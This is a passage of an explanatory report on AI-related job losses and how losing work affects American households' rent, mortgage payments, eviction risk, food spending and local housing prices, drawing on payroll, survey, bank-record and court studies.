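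The report also found that, in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, the share barely changed. This fits the payroll evidence on young workers. But postings are a rough guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

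### Why losses may appear before new jobs

Even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it removes, the losses may come first. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares two software businesses. An established one uses AI to resolve support tickets. It already has customers, a queue of tickets and standards for a good answer, so it needs fewer staff hours almost at once. In the other, an entrepreneur uses the same AI to write a new product. The code may be ready quickly, but the product must prove reliable and find customers before the business can pay anyone. Until then, the founder may work without a wage to cover rent, and payroll statistics do not record that work.

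Esposito and Zhang looked for this sequence in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost 1 million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. These numbers partly reflect how the statistics work. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, while an older one can also shrink or close, so new firms usually supply much of the net growth regardless of the technology.

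The comparison between industries is more informative. By 1982, industries with one standard deviation more exposure to automation patents had lost about 5 percentage points more employment at their older firms, measured against total employment in 1978. Newer firms had made up less than 1 point of that. By 1998, newer firms seemed to have made up about 6 points of a 9-point loss, but the later estimates are too imprecise to rely on. There is therefore good evidence that losses came early, but only weak evidence that new firms later replaced the jobs.

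In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. When the same improvement spreads over seven years, as they think is happening, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. A drop that small would be hard to find in national data. They found no relation between AI exposure and jobs gained or lost at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026, but they acknowledge that they would see the same result if AI had no effect on payrolls.

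Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10% to 20% more new businesses forming in industries where AI can do much of a founder's work. Both researchers work at micro1, an AI company, so they have some interest in an optimistic conclusion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have fewer and more senior staff, so a rise in new firms may not bring a matching rise in entry-level jobs.

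### Projections of future losses

The employment data lag behind the technology. The ADP records end in June 2026, and the Budget Lab data that Meng and Chen re-examined end in March. Employers also take time to test a system and change their hiring plans, so many decisions in these records reflect AI from 2024 or 2025. AI was already improving quickly by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best score on one set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The systems now on sale are far more capable and can carry out long tasks that earlier ones could only help with. Small effects so far are therefore weak evidence that future effects will be small, and planning for future effects requires projections.

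*Workforce in motion*, a report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new ones over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects the demand for workers. The report does not predict that these workers will be unemployed, and it expects that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

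The McKinsey projection shows job losses in a different part of the labour market than the payroll data do. More than 70% of the projected declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths, mostly in office support, retail and transport. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could enter growing work with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

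Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, has published several scenarios for 2032. In the one where AI replaces tasks, unemployment could reach 21.2% in the information sector, 11.8% in finance and 10.7% in business services, according to HR Dive. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. Hiring Lab also considers cases in which AI only makes workers more productive or creates new tasks for them ("reinstatement" in the task model).

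The most dramatic estimate has the weakest basis. In 2025 the minority staff of the US Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions (HELP) published an estimate, obtained by asking ChatGPT, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs. That would be more than half of all US jobs and about nine times McKinsey's central figure.

Using a language model to rate tasks can be reasonable. In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings only to sort occupations by exposure to AI, then counted the jobs in payroll records. The Senate staff treated ChatGPT's judgement about what AI could replace as an estimate of jobs lost. That estimate doesn't account for whether employers would find the replacement cheaper, whether customers would accept it, or whether lower prices would lead people to buy more. In the payroll data, the most exposed fifth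 of occupations had 4% more jobs in June 2026 than when ChatGPT came out.

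## Rent, mortgages and eviction after a job loss

Most American renters who lose a job still pay their rent in full. Those who fall behind usually keep their homes, because landlords often wait for the money. *Landlords as Lenders of Last Resort?* (Pattison, 2025) measured both patterns using two household surveys that ended years before generative AI.

### Missed payments after a job loss

The larger survey, run by the government, covered up to 43,500 households at a time. Pattison used its data on missed housing payments and evictions from 1991 to 2010. In the other survey, RAND's American Life Panel, about 1,800 people reported their spending on housing and other things every month or quarter from 2008 to 2016.

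Pattison started with households in which nobody was unemployed, then compared those that later lost a job with those that did not. Some people quit their jobs and skip the rent because they are about to move, which would make job loss look more harmful than it is. So Pattison repeated the analysis using only job losses caused by layoffs, bankruptcies and sales of businesses, and the results for missed payments hardly changed.

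In the larger survey, among those who became unemployed, 20% of renters and 12% of owners with a mortgage missed a housing payment within the year. Some would have missed one anyway, so the table shows how much Pattison attributes to the job loss itself.

| Effect of a job loss | Renters | Owners with a mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a housing payment | +9.3 points | +6.4 points |
| Average spending on housing over the next two quarters | −7.5% | −3.5% |
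| Chance of eviction | +0.9 points | about 0 |

For every 1,000 renters who lose a job, about 93 more miss a payment and about 9 more lose their home through eviction. Pattison concludes that 5% to 10% of the missed payments caused by job loss lead to eviction. When the analysis covers only layoffs and business failures, the increase in evictions is too small to distinguish from zero.

People may not report an eviction, or may leave under pressure before the landlord goes to court, so Pattison also checked how many moved. About 70% of renters who missed payments after a job loss were still in the same home a year later, and 55% after two years. Renters who paid in full moved at almost the same rate. Owners who missed payments were about 5 percentage points more likely to move within a year than owners who paid, though some may have chosen to sell.

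Savings mattered more than whether people rented or owned. Losing a job raised the chance of a missed payment by about 10 percentage points among households with less than $1,550 in bank accounts and shares, and by about 5 points among those with at least $6,240. Renters fell behind more often mainly because they had less saved.

These figures may be too low for today's renters. The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey found that 23% of all renters, most of whom had not lost a job, had fallen behind on rent at some point in the previous year. The two surveys ask different questions, but Pattison's sample also leaves out tenants in public or subsidised housing and anyone who was already unemployed.

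### Late rent as a loan

A tenant who pays late still lives in the flat but has more cash that month. Leaving aside moving costs, Pattison's model of the household budget comes down to:

Money for food and other bills = income + savings and loans used − rent due + rent left unpaid

Unpaid rent works like a loan from the landlord, though a tenant can borrow this way only while living in the home. The tenant still owes the money after moving out, and the landlord can sue for it. Owing rent can be cheaper than using a credit card because landlords often waive late fees, and some forgive part of the debt or accept repairs and cleaning instead of money.

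Most households in the RAND panel paid their full housing costs after a job loss, but a few cut their payments a lot. At the tenth percentile, housing payments fell by 16% because of the job loss. On a typical bill of $1,200 a month, that cut frees over $1,000 in six months and replaces nearly 5% of the lost income. Pattison notes that unemployed people who can still get formal credit borrow about the same share of their lost income.

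Landlords have good reasons to delay evicting tenants who fall behind on rent. Pattison cites an estimate that an eviction costs $3,500 in total, or about three months of a $1,200 rent. In a survey during the pandemic, 20% of landlords intended to evict tenants three to five months behind, and 70% would evict those six months or more behind. Many places restricted evictions at the time, so landlords may be less patient now.

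When renters lose their jobs, landlords bear much of the cost. Pattison found that renters' payments dropped for about three months after a job loss and were back to normal after about six. Payments did not then rise above normal, as they would have if tenants had been paying off their arrears, so some of the unpaid rent is probably lost for good. Landlords might respond by raising rents or turning away applicants with unsteady incomes, but Pattison did not measure this.

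For the example household, whether this kind of loan works depends on how soon the higher earner finds a job and what it pays. After the layoff the household is $800 a month short, and its savings last two and a half months. If it then pays $800 less rent each month, it will owe $2,800 six months after the layoff. If the higher earner returns to the old wage, the household will have $700 a month to spare and can repay the debt in four months. If the new job pays 25% less, as in the Pennsylvania study, the household will be $50 short every month and cannot repay the debt. If benefits run out before the higher earner finds a job, the shortfall grows to $2,300 a month, which is more than rent and utilities combined.

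### Why owners stop paying the mortgage

Homeowners can fall behind for the same reason as renters, but may also have a motive to stop paying that renters lack. When house prices fall, some owners owe more than their home is worth, which economists call being "underwater" or having negative equity. These owners might choose to stop paying the mortgage even with a good income, which is known as strategic default. Earlier studies estimated that 30% to 70% of defaults in the Great Recession were strategic.

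In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) found that owing more than the home was worth was the sole cause of about 6% of defaults among borrowers in that position. They used JPMorgan Chase's mortgage and bank account records to see what happened to borrowers' incomes before they defaulted. Their sample covers about 139,000 defaults between 2008 and 2015, with default defined as falling three payments behind.

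Previous researchers had struggled to tell which defaulters had suffered a setback such as job loss, illness or divorce. Ganong and Noel got around this with a comparison group. An owner whose home is worth more than the mortgage gains nothing by walking away, so they assumed that any such owner who defaulted had suffered some setback. The fall in these owners' incomes shows what a default caused by a setback looks like in bank records. They then checked how closely underwater defaulters resembled them:

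Share of underwater defaults that needed a setback = (A − C) ÷ (B − C)

Each letter is an average fall in monthly income, as a percentage of the monthly mortgage payment. A is for underwater owners who defaulted (87.1%), B is for other owners who defaulted (92.8%), and C is for all underwater owners, whether or not they defaulted (0.9%). The result is 94%. If underwater defaulters had stopped paying only because they owed more than their homes were worth, their incomes would have fallen by the same average amount as those of all underwater owners, and the result would have been zero.

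Ganong and Noel used regional differences in how sharply house prices swing to estimate that 30% of defaults by underwater borrowers would not have happened without negative equity. That 30% includes the 6% of defaults that were purely strategic and another 24% that required both negative equity and a setback. The remaining 70% would have happened whatever the home was worth.

A "setback" here means anything, other than negative equity, that leads an owner to default, so the 94% is not the share of defaults caused by unemployment. The method also assumes that a setback reduces income by the same amount on average in both groups. Ganong and Noel could check this assumption for unemployment, and it held.

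It is less clear why so few people walk away from their mortgages. In the economic model that Ganong and Noel tested, default would be this rare only if owners disliked it as much as a permanent 25% cut in their consumption. Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?*, find that much milder drawbacks to defaulting are enough once a model treats rents realistically, because someone who gives up a house still has to pay for somewhere to live.

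Home equity gives limited protection against default. Owners whose homes were worth at least as much as they owed made up 62% of the defaults in the sample. They could in principle have sold their homes or borrowed against them, but a sale takes time and lenders are wary of people without a wage. Six months before default, these owners had an average of $1,529 in their bank accounts and a monthly mortgage payment of $1,141.

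### How long owners and renters have

An owner who stops paying usually has much longer to recover than a renter. Foreclosure, the process by which a lender takes and sells the home, ends an average of 22 months after the first missed mortgage payment, according to research that Pattison cites. The time varies with the state and the economy. Nearly 70% of seriously late mortgages are up to date again or have new terms within two years.

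To evict a renter, the landlord gives notice, files a court case, wins a judgment and has a sheriff or marshal remove the tenant. Pattison says the whole process takes several months. In *Housing and Employment Insecurity among the Working Poor*, Desmond and Gershenson (2016) write that it often takes only a month from the first notice, and that many American cities require just five days' notice.

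The difference affects how much a household can borrow by not paying. An owner with a monthly payment of $1,363, the average for underwater defaulters in the Chase records, would miss about $30,000 in payments over 22 months. A renter paying $1,200 a month, whose landlord waits three months and then takes two more to evict, would miss $6,000. The owner's debt keeps growing, though, and can use up any equity in the home.

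Longer notice periods might let tenants delay more payments. Pattison found that renters who lost a job were more likely to miss payments in states that require landlords to give at least five days' notice before filing for eviction. Other differences between state laws had no clear effect, perhaps because the sample was too small to detect one.

### What an eviction does to a tenant

Landlords file more than two million eviction cases in American courts each year. In *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2022) report that the United States has 1.5 times as many cases per renter as Canada, which ranks second, and at least 3.8 times as many as ten other countries with data. American evidence on eviction may therefore be a poor guide to countries where landlords rarely go to court.

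Collinson and colleagues linked about a million eviction cases from New York City and Cook County, which includes Chicago, to records of earnings, shelter stays, credit and hospital visits. A hearing typically lasts a few minutes. Only 1% of tenants in New York and 3% in Cook County had a lawyer, while most landlords did.

Tenants in these courts had already seen their earnings fall and their unpaid bills and hospital visits rise over the previous two years, especially those who went on to lose their case. Simply comparing evicted tenants with others would therefore mean treating these earlier problems as effects of eviction.

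The courts assign cases to courtrooms at random, and some judges order evictions more often than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, and one orders 600 evictions while the other orders 700. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups of tenants should be alike apart from the 100 extra orders. If three or four more people from the stricter judge's group are later in homeless shelters, the extra orders are probably the reason.

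By this method, an eviction order had the following effects:

| Outcome | Change caused by an eviction order |
|---|---|
| Living at a new address, first year | +8 points |
| Staying in an emergency shelter, first year | +3.4 points, an increase of more than three times the rate without an order |
| Earnings per quarter, first year | −$323 (8%) |
| Earnings per quarter, second year | −$613 (14%) |
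| Hospital visits, first year (New York only) | +0.19 per person (29%) |
| Credit score, second year | −16.5 points |

Women and Black tenants accounted for most of the effects on housing and earnings. Most of the earnings loss occurred within two years, but tenants' credit and debt problems were still growing five or six years later. Poor credit makes it harder to rent another home.

The shelter figure understates homelessness because people who sleep on a relative's sofa or in a car do not appear in shelter records. The method measures only the effect of the order, and only in cases where a strict judge and a lenient one would disagree, so it excludes tenants so far behind that any judge would evict them. Officers forcibly removed tenants in 26% of orders in Cook County and 31% in New York. Other tenants left beforehand or reached an agreement with the landlord.

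### When losing a home costs someone a job

An eviction can also put the household's remaining wage at risk. Desmond and Gershenson used a 2009 to 2011 survey of Milwaukee renters, 689 of whom had worked in the previous year. They counted court evictions, informal evictions, foreclosures on the landlord and condemned buildings as forced moves. They compared workers who had been forced to move with workers of similar age, race, education and family type who had not, and accounted for earlier job losses and break-ups.

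The workers forced to move were 11 to 22 percentage points more likely to lose their job afterwards. Desmond and Gershenson suggest that people miss shifts to go to court or look at flats, end up living further from work, and make mistakes because they are worried. Low-paid jobs often come with no paid leave, which makes it hard to take time off.

The court records support a weaker version of the claim. Collinson and colleagues found that an eviction order reduced the share of quarters in which a tenant had any work by only 1.5 percentage points in the first year, a difference that could be due to chance. This is partly compatible with the Milwaukee estimate, because someone who loses one job and finds a worse one within three months would count as employed throughout, with lower earnings. But the Milwaukee estimate is probably too high, because matching protects less well than random assignment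 against hidden causes, such as an illness that makes someone lose both home and job.

Desmond and Gershenson also found that losing a job made a forced move more likely, but this effect was about a tenth as large as the effect of a forced move on job loss. Only half of the tenants forced out after missing rent blamed a loss of income, according to a summary of the study by NLIHC, an American housing coalition. Both findings fit Pattison's evidence that few job losses end in eviction.

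### The Washington area after federal job cuts

The Washington area shows what can happen when many office workers lose their jobs at once, although the cause there was the Trump administration's 2025 cuts to federal jobs and grants rather than automation. Brookings' *After the fork* reports that the region lost 14.3% of its federal jobs that year and that private employment also declined. The Economic Policy Institute calculated that the share of working-age residents with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points nationally.

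In September 2026, Gallup and the Greater Washington Community Foundation published a survey of nearly 3,000 residents of the region (Chu, 2026, *Ahead of election, Prince George's residents feel change is possible, survey says*). About a third were very or somewhat worried about paying their rent or mortgage, and about one in ten said they had been unable to provide adequate housing for their family at some point in the past year (Associated Press, 2026, *How sweeping job cuts have reshaped life and job prospects*).

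Worry about housing payments was lower than in the previous survey. The Washington Times (2024) gives the earlier figures as 52% in summer 2023 and 31% in January 2020. After roughly 100,000 job losses, the share was about the same as before the pandemic. People who lost their jobs may still have been struggling, because most residents kept their wages and a regional average can hide severe trouble in a smaller group. The survey also missed people who had already left the area to find work or cheaper housing.

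The cuts also affected many households with higher incomes or savings. Among those with incomes of $90,000 or more, 58% said the cuts had affected them, compared with 48% of lower-income households. In a food bank's May 2025 survey, described by CNN, 74% of affected families were drawing on savings, and 24% had withdrawn retirement funds early. Lower-income residents were still more worried about housing payments, as were renters.

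Some people with savings and good salaries still had trouble paying for housing after losing their jobs. The Associated Press interviewed Sam Trumbull, who had earned over $130,000 at the Department of Agriculture and took a year to find part-time work. Trumbull's household was living on $2,000 a month and had to arrange to pause its mortgage payments. Amanda Nataro, a single mother who lost a job at the US Agency for International Development, asked the landlord for a lower rent and soon found work that paid much less.

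### How job losses from AI might differ

None of these studies identifies people who lost their jobs to AI. Pattison's data end in 2016, Ganong and Noel's in 2015, and the court cases in 2016. The studies provide good evidence that losing income leads to missed payments, and there is no obvious reason a tenant with the same savings and the same loss of income would act differently because software was the cause. But they cannot show how many missed payments AI has caused.

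Job losses from AI could affect different people than other job losses do. The clearest sign of AI's effect in the employment data is weaker hiring of young people, who may have no rent to fall behind on. Experienced office workers are more likely to have savings or own a home, so if AI displaced them, missed payments might take a year or more to appear.

How long the loss of income lasts may matter most. Paying rent late helps a tenant whose old income will return. Pattison found that missed payments were more common where unemployment lasted longer and income fell further. Braxton and Taska found that workers whose skills have lost value tend to return to lower pay, which leaves them less money to repay overdue rent.

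Widespread layoffs would also change the landlord's position. A landlord with 20 flats loses 5% of the rent if one tenant stops paying and 25% if five do, which might leave too little to pay the building's mortgage. Evicting all five would make little sense if nobody else in town could afford the flats. Pattison's surveys cover the Great Recession, when many people were out of work at once, but the published results do not show whether landlords became more patient or less.

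## Food after a job loss

Americans who lose a job cut their spending on food only slightly at first, then by more when their unemployment benefits run out, usually after about six months. Households may be able to pay rent late, but they have to pay for groceries when they buy them, so those that run short of cash must buy less food, buy cheaper food or get it free.

### Spending before and after benefits end

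Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, tracked monthly spending in the Chase bank and card records of 182,000 households that received unemployment insurance between January 2014 and June 2016. Nondurable spending, which includes groceries, restaurant meals and fuel, fell by 6% when the job ended and by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted. When benefits stopped, it fell by 12%, more than in all the previous months combined.

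Among people still out of work when their benefits ended, grocery spending fell by 16%, drugstore spending by 15%, and out-of-pocket medical spending by 14%. Many others had found a job by then. The drop lasted at least five months, so people were not just eating food they had stored. During unemployment as a whole, food spending fell by about 6%, close to what earlier research based on a household survey had found.

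Differences between states make it fairly clear that the loss of benefits caused the second fall. Most states in the study paid benefits for six months, but Florida paid them for only four. Floridians cut their spending sharply after four months, while spending in the six-month states was steady. If the cause were simply half a year without work, the fall would have come at six months in Florida too.

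### Why people seem not to have saved

Although job loss is often a surprise, households know in advance when their unemployment benefits will end. If they saved a little beforehand to spread the loss over many months, their spending would decline gradually instead of dropping suddenly in the month the benefits stop. The sharp fall in spending in the bank records therefore suggests that many households had not saved for it.

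Even small savings would have helped. The example household from earlier sections spends $900 a month on food, so a 16% cut would be $144. If it saved $25 a week during six months of benefits, it would have $650, enough to delay that cut by more than four months.

Economists often attribute such falls in spending to poor households being unable to borrow, but people can prepare for a known loss by saving. Ganong and Noel also found that the fall was too large to be explained by people having expected to be back at work by then. The monthly chance of finding a job rose from 19% to 26% in the last month of benefits, less than half the increase needed. Their data best fit a model in which about a third of the people whose benefits run out give little weight to the future.

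This behaviour doesn't mean that saving would have been easy. The example household is $800 short every month while it receives benefits, so it would have to cut spending deeply before it could save anything. In the bank records, households with few savings cut their spending more both when the job ended and when benefits ended. Few people borrowed much to fill the gap. Balances on Chase credit cards rose by only about $20 a month.

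### Lower spending and worse meals

People can spend less on food without eating worse. Those without work have more time to compare prices and cook from scratch, and they no longer buy lunch near the office. These changes could explain some of the 6% fall in spending at the start of unemployment, but probably not much. Ganong and Noel estimate that the temporary loss of income accounts for $127 of the $158 fall in monthly nondurable spending at that point.

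Extra time cannot explain the later fall, because someone whose benefits run out has already been at home for months and gains no new hours for cooking. The sudden 16% cut in groceries therefore probably means poorer food. Ganong and Noel cite research by Aguiar and Hurst, who compared what employed and unemployed people ate. A drop in spending of about this size went with a nine-percentage-point fall in the share of households eating any fresh fruit and a five-point rise in the share eating hot dogs or processed lunch meat.

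Bank records don't show food that people get free from relatives or food banks, or groceries bought with SNAP, which comes on its own payment card. If a family began receiving SNAP when its unemployment benefits ended, its bank records would overstate how much it had cut its groceries.

### Paying the rent first

When benefits ended, households cut their spending on groceries by 16%, but their spending on utilities, insurance, loan instalments and credit card bills fell only slightly. The data on rent are less clear, because Ganong and Noel could not tell what paper cheques had paid for. However, households face a penalty for missing the rent, as they do for missing a bill, but not for buying fewer groceries.

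Renters also cut other spending when their rent goes up. JPMorganChase's *When the rent comes due* (2025) followed 85,297 renters whose rent rose between August 2021 and July 2023 and who stayed in the same ZIP code. The average increase was 6.6%, or $86 a month. Their nondurable spending fell by 1.1% to 2.3% and did not recover within the five months studied. Nondurable spending averaged $1,592 a month, so a 2.3% cut is about $37. Spending on durable goods such as furniture fell by a similar percentage, but from a smaller base of about $410.

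This is evidence that people prioritize rent over other spending, although nondurable spending includes much more than food. The renters also still had incomes, and an $86 rent increase is much smaller than a lost wage. Even $86 can be a lot for the poorest tenants, though. JPMorganChase quotes a Harvard estimate that the median low-income renter had only $310 left after paying rent in 2022.

Renters do not always put rent ahead of food after losing a job. Pattison found that their housing payments fell by an average of 7.5% after a job loss, slightly more in percentage terms than food spending falls during unemployment, though most tenants still paid in full.

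Cutting back on groceries can cover only a small shortfall. Once benefits end, the example household is $2,300 a month short, and cutting groceries by 16% saves only $144. If the household pays the rent in full, it has $200 left for everything else and will need free food, SNAP or both.

### Surveys of people who lost work

Researchers usually measure whether people have enough to eat by asking them. *Job Loss and Food Insecurity during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Milovanska-Farrington, 2021) uses a Census Bureau survey of about 414,000 people from August to October 2020. It compares households that had lost a job since mid-March with households that had not, adjusting for income, education, family size and other differences.

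| Food in the past week | All respondents | Difference associated with a job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Enough of the kinds wanted | 67.7% | −24.3 points |
| Enough, but not the kinds wanted | 25.6% | +16.3 points |
| Sometimes not enough | 5.3% | +6.5 points |
| Often not enough | 1.5% | +1.4 points |

Two-thirds of the difference is from people having enough to eat but not the food they wanted. The remaining 8 percentage points are from people not having enough to eat. Among those who had lost a job, people who were working when they answered were 7.3 points more likely to have enough of the food they wanted than those who were not.

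The 8-point difference probably overstates the effect of job loss itself. The survey compares different people at one time, and those who lost work in 2020 may already have been struggling. Among respondents who said they'd had enough of the food they wanted before the pandemic, the difference in food insufficiency was less than 4 points. Milovanska-Farrington would have preferred to study only people whose employers had closed or laid them off, since a closure has little to do with a worker's health or family. But the survey recorded why people weren't working only if they were still out of work, so the analysis also includes people who stopped working because they were ill or had children at home. It also adjusts for whether households received SNAP or free food. Losing a job makes both more likely, so this adjustment could distort the result in either direction.

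Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. *Food Insecurity Transitions and Changes in Employment and Earnings*, a study from the research firm Mathematica, covers nearly 3,500 people in a job training programme for SNAP recipients. They answered surveys 12 and 36 months after joining, between 2017 and 2020. Those who had lost a job two months before the second survey had 2.67 times the odds of becoming food insecure compared with the others. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the others became food insecure, this would mean 40% of those who had lost a job did. The margin of error is wide, and on the same assumption the true figure could be from 24% to 59%.

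An illness between the two surveys could still have made someone lose both a job and the ability to shop or cook, so this result too is an association. Everyone in the study was poor enough to have received SNAP, and an office worker with savings would probably fare better. A study of 331 low-income families in Toronto, which Milovanska-Farrington cites, likewise found more food insecurity when income and employment worsened.

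Together, these studies make it very likely that job loss causes some people to go short of food, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The best causal evidence comes from the bank records, which measure spending rather than hunger.

### Why the national rate did not rise in 2020

More than 22 million Americans lost a job between February and October 2020, according to a count Milovanska-Farrington quotes, but the large increase in food insecurity that many researchers predicted did not happen. *The End of the Food Security Supplement in the Current Population Survey* (Rachidi and Gundersen, 2026) shows that 10.5% of households were food insecure in both 2019 and 2020, and 10.2% were in 2021. The main reason is probably that the government greatly expanded aid in 2020 and 2021.

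The national rate of food insecurity can stay flat even when people who lost work are struggling to get enough food. If 10% of households lose a job and their rate of food insecurity rises by 8 percentage points, that adds only 0.8 points to the national rate, which a 0.9-point fall among all other households would offset.

The national food insecurity rate often changes for reasons unrelated to jobs. It barely moved between 2011 and 2014, even though unemployment fell and food prices were low. It rose from 10.2% in 2021 to 13.7% in 2024, while unemployment was low. Research described by Douglas attributes much of that increase to inflation and the end of pandemic food aid.

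### What is left after the federal survey

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) cancelled its survey of food insecurity without creating a replacement. USDA (2025) called the annual reports redundant and costly, said it had more timely and accurate data to use instead, and argued that food insecurity had stayed "virtually unchanged" while SNAP spending rose by 87% between 2019 and 2023. The department's own figures contradict its claim about food insecurity. A year later the survey had still not returned, according to Bread for the World's *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026), although members of Congress had introduced a bill to restore it.

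Several smaller surveys continue. The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), an anti-hunger group, has summarised the June 2025 results of the Census Bureau's short survey on food insufficiency. The Urban Institute's *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2025, As Safety Net Cuts Loom* (2026) uses a privately run survey of adults. *Food Insecurity and Consumer Pessimism* (2026), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, uses a panel of about 1,200 household heads.

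| Survey | Period people report on | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| USDA (ended) | 12 months | 13.7% of households food insecure in 2024 |
| Census Bureau | 7 days | 18 million households without enough food in June 2025 |
| Urban Institute | 12 months | 24.2% of adults in food-insecure households in December 2025 |
| New York Fed | 3 months | More households short of food in February 2026 than in October 2025 |

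None of these results can extend the USDA series. The Census Bureau's 18 million refers to food insufficiency, which is much rarer than the food insecurity that USDA counted in 18.3 million households in 2024. On USDA's figures, about 6 million households had insufficient food in December 2024. A difference between the surveys is a more likely explanation than a tripling in six months. FRAC warns that the newer survey has a limited sample and a low response rate. Only about a third of the households without enough food said they could not afford more, while about half said they had safety concerns about going to the store. Job loss would mainly affect whether households can afford food.

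The case for ending the USDA survey depends on other federal surveys continuing. AEI's *Why the USDA Is Justified in Ending the Food Security Survey* cites the National Health Interview Survey, which found that 5.9% of adults experienced food insecurity in 2021. But FRAC (2025) reports that this survey's food questions appear to have ended after 2024. Rachidi, who also works at AEI, and Gundersen want the USDA survey back. They also want it to pay more attention to very low food security, because they think campaigners often misuse the broader rate as a count of hungry people.

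Rachidi and Gundersen give an example of how the survey exposed weak research. Several studies with small, unrepresentative samples had reported that over half of college students were food insecure. The USDA data for 2014 to 2018 put the rate at 9% to 10% for full-time students aged 18 to 25, and at 17% to 18% for nonstudents of the same age. There is no current benchmark for checking a similar claim now, such as a report that half of all laid-off programmers are going hungry.

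States could collect their own data, and Maine plans to publish a report by early 2027. But Elaine Waxman of the Urban Institute called regular state surveys "extremely challenging and very expensive," according to WUSF's *USDA released its annual food security report* (2026).

### Finding an effect of AI

Even the old survey would have struggled to detect job losses from AI in the national rate. A rough calculation is:

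Rise in the national rate (points) = share of households that lose a job × rise in their risk of food insecurity (points)

If employers had turned all the working time saved by AI into job cuts, the United States would have lost about 3.6 million jobs, as calculated earlier from Meng and Chen's figures. If each loss fell on a different household, about 2.7% of households would be affected. If each loss also raised the household's risk of food insecurity by 10 percentage points, somewhat more than the pandemic survey found for food insufficiency, the national rate would rise by about 0.3 points. Chance alone could move the measured rate by that much in a sample of 40,000 households, and the rate rose by 3.5 points between 2021 and 2024 for other reasons.

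The survey would have been more useful for testing whether food insecurity was rising faster in households that depended on occupations exposed to AI than in other households. It was part of the government's monthly labour survey, so researchers knew respondents' jobs and occupations and could observe some households again a year later. Because the data end in 2024, researchers can make this comparison only for the period before most of the decline in young people's hiring could have affected food budgets.

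Researchers can still use the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same American families for decades and included food insecurity questions from 2015 to 2025, though its sample is much smaller. They could also repeat the bank-account study with people who have lost jobs in exposed occupations, but that would still leave out graduates who never found a first job.

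## House prices and rents in places that lose or gain jobs

In March 2026 Redfin, an American property company, found that 59% of survey respondents expected AI to eliminate jobs and make homes harder to afford. Their expectations don't show what AI will do to housing costs. In American factory towns that lost jobs, housing generally became cheaper compared with other places. In San Francisco, where much of the income from AI is concentrated, rents have risen fast.

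### Why housing gets cheaper where work disappears

When a town loses jobs, people with less education are more likely to stay than graduates. The usual explanation is that moving is harder for them. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (Notowidigdo, 2020) tests another explanation, that lower housing costs and government benefits make up for more of their losses.

In Notowidigdo's model, wages fall when local employers need fewer workers, and some people leave. Each departure reduces demand for housing, so rents fall. People stop leaving once rents are so low that the next person would gain nothing by moving. If moving cost nothing and nobody received benefits, that point would come when:

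Fall in rent (%) = fall in wages (%) ÷ housing's share of spending

If wages fell by 6%, and workers spent 30% of their money on housing and could move freely, rents would fall by 20%, enough to offset the lost pay. A poorer worker who spends 40% of their money on housing would save 8% of their budget, more than the 6% they lost in pay. This fall in rents is much larger than the earlier rule linking rents to local income would give, because that rule leaves out migration. In practice, moving is costly and benefits replace some income, so fewer people leave and rents fall less.

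Because houses last for decades, a shrinking town keeps nearly all of its homes. If 50 of its 1,000 households leave, landlords cut rents to fill the empty homes, and some people stay because rents are lower. In a growing town, builders add homes as people arrive, so the population can rise a lot. A gain in jobs should therefore raise a town's population by more than an equal loss of jobs would lower it.

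Notowidigdo found this pattern in US census data, using each city's mix of industries to predict changes in demand for workers, as the robot studies did. Increases in demand raised the population more than equal decreases reduced it, especially among low-skill workers. Wages, house values and rents also responded strongly, but with no sign that increases had larger effects than decreases.

Moving costs were modest at most, and about the same for low-skill and high-skill workers. Public assistance explains most of the difference in how many of each group leave, and the larger share of income that poorer people spend on housing explains less. Much of the cost of local job losses therefore passes from workers to homeowners, landlords and public assistance programmes.

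This result applies to low-skill workers as a group, and lower rent falls far short of replacing a whole wage. The estimate of moving costs assumes that a place losing jobs does not become less pleasant in ways the data miss, such as through shop closures. If it does, more people have a reason to leave, and the true cost of moving must be higher than Notowidigdo estimates to explain why they stay.

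Cheap housing can also keep people where there is little work. A tenant who pays $700 a month and would pay $1,500 near jobs has to find another $800 a month, plus a deposit, before receiving a first paycheck. Staying may make sense each month but still reduce the tenant's chance of ever finding a job. Notowidigdo simulated replacing benefits with payments for moving. In the simulation, low-skill workers left in numbers closer to those of high-skill workers, but job losses still reduced the population less than job gains raised it, because the existing houses remained.

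### Slower price growth in manufacturing areas

Feng, Jaimovich and colleagues (2022), in *Location, Location, Location*, used tens of millions of home sales to compare American areas that had many factory jobs in 2000 with areas that had few. The share of workers employed in factories typically differed by 6.7 percentage points between the two. Between 2001 and 2006, house prices grew by 3.1 percentage points less each year in the high-manufacturing areas. The difference in annual growth was 4.6 points for the cheapest third of homes and 3.0 points for the most expensive third.

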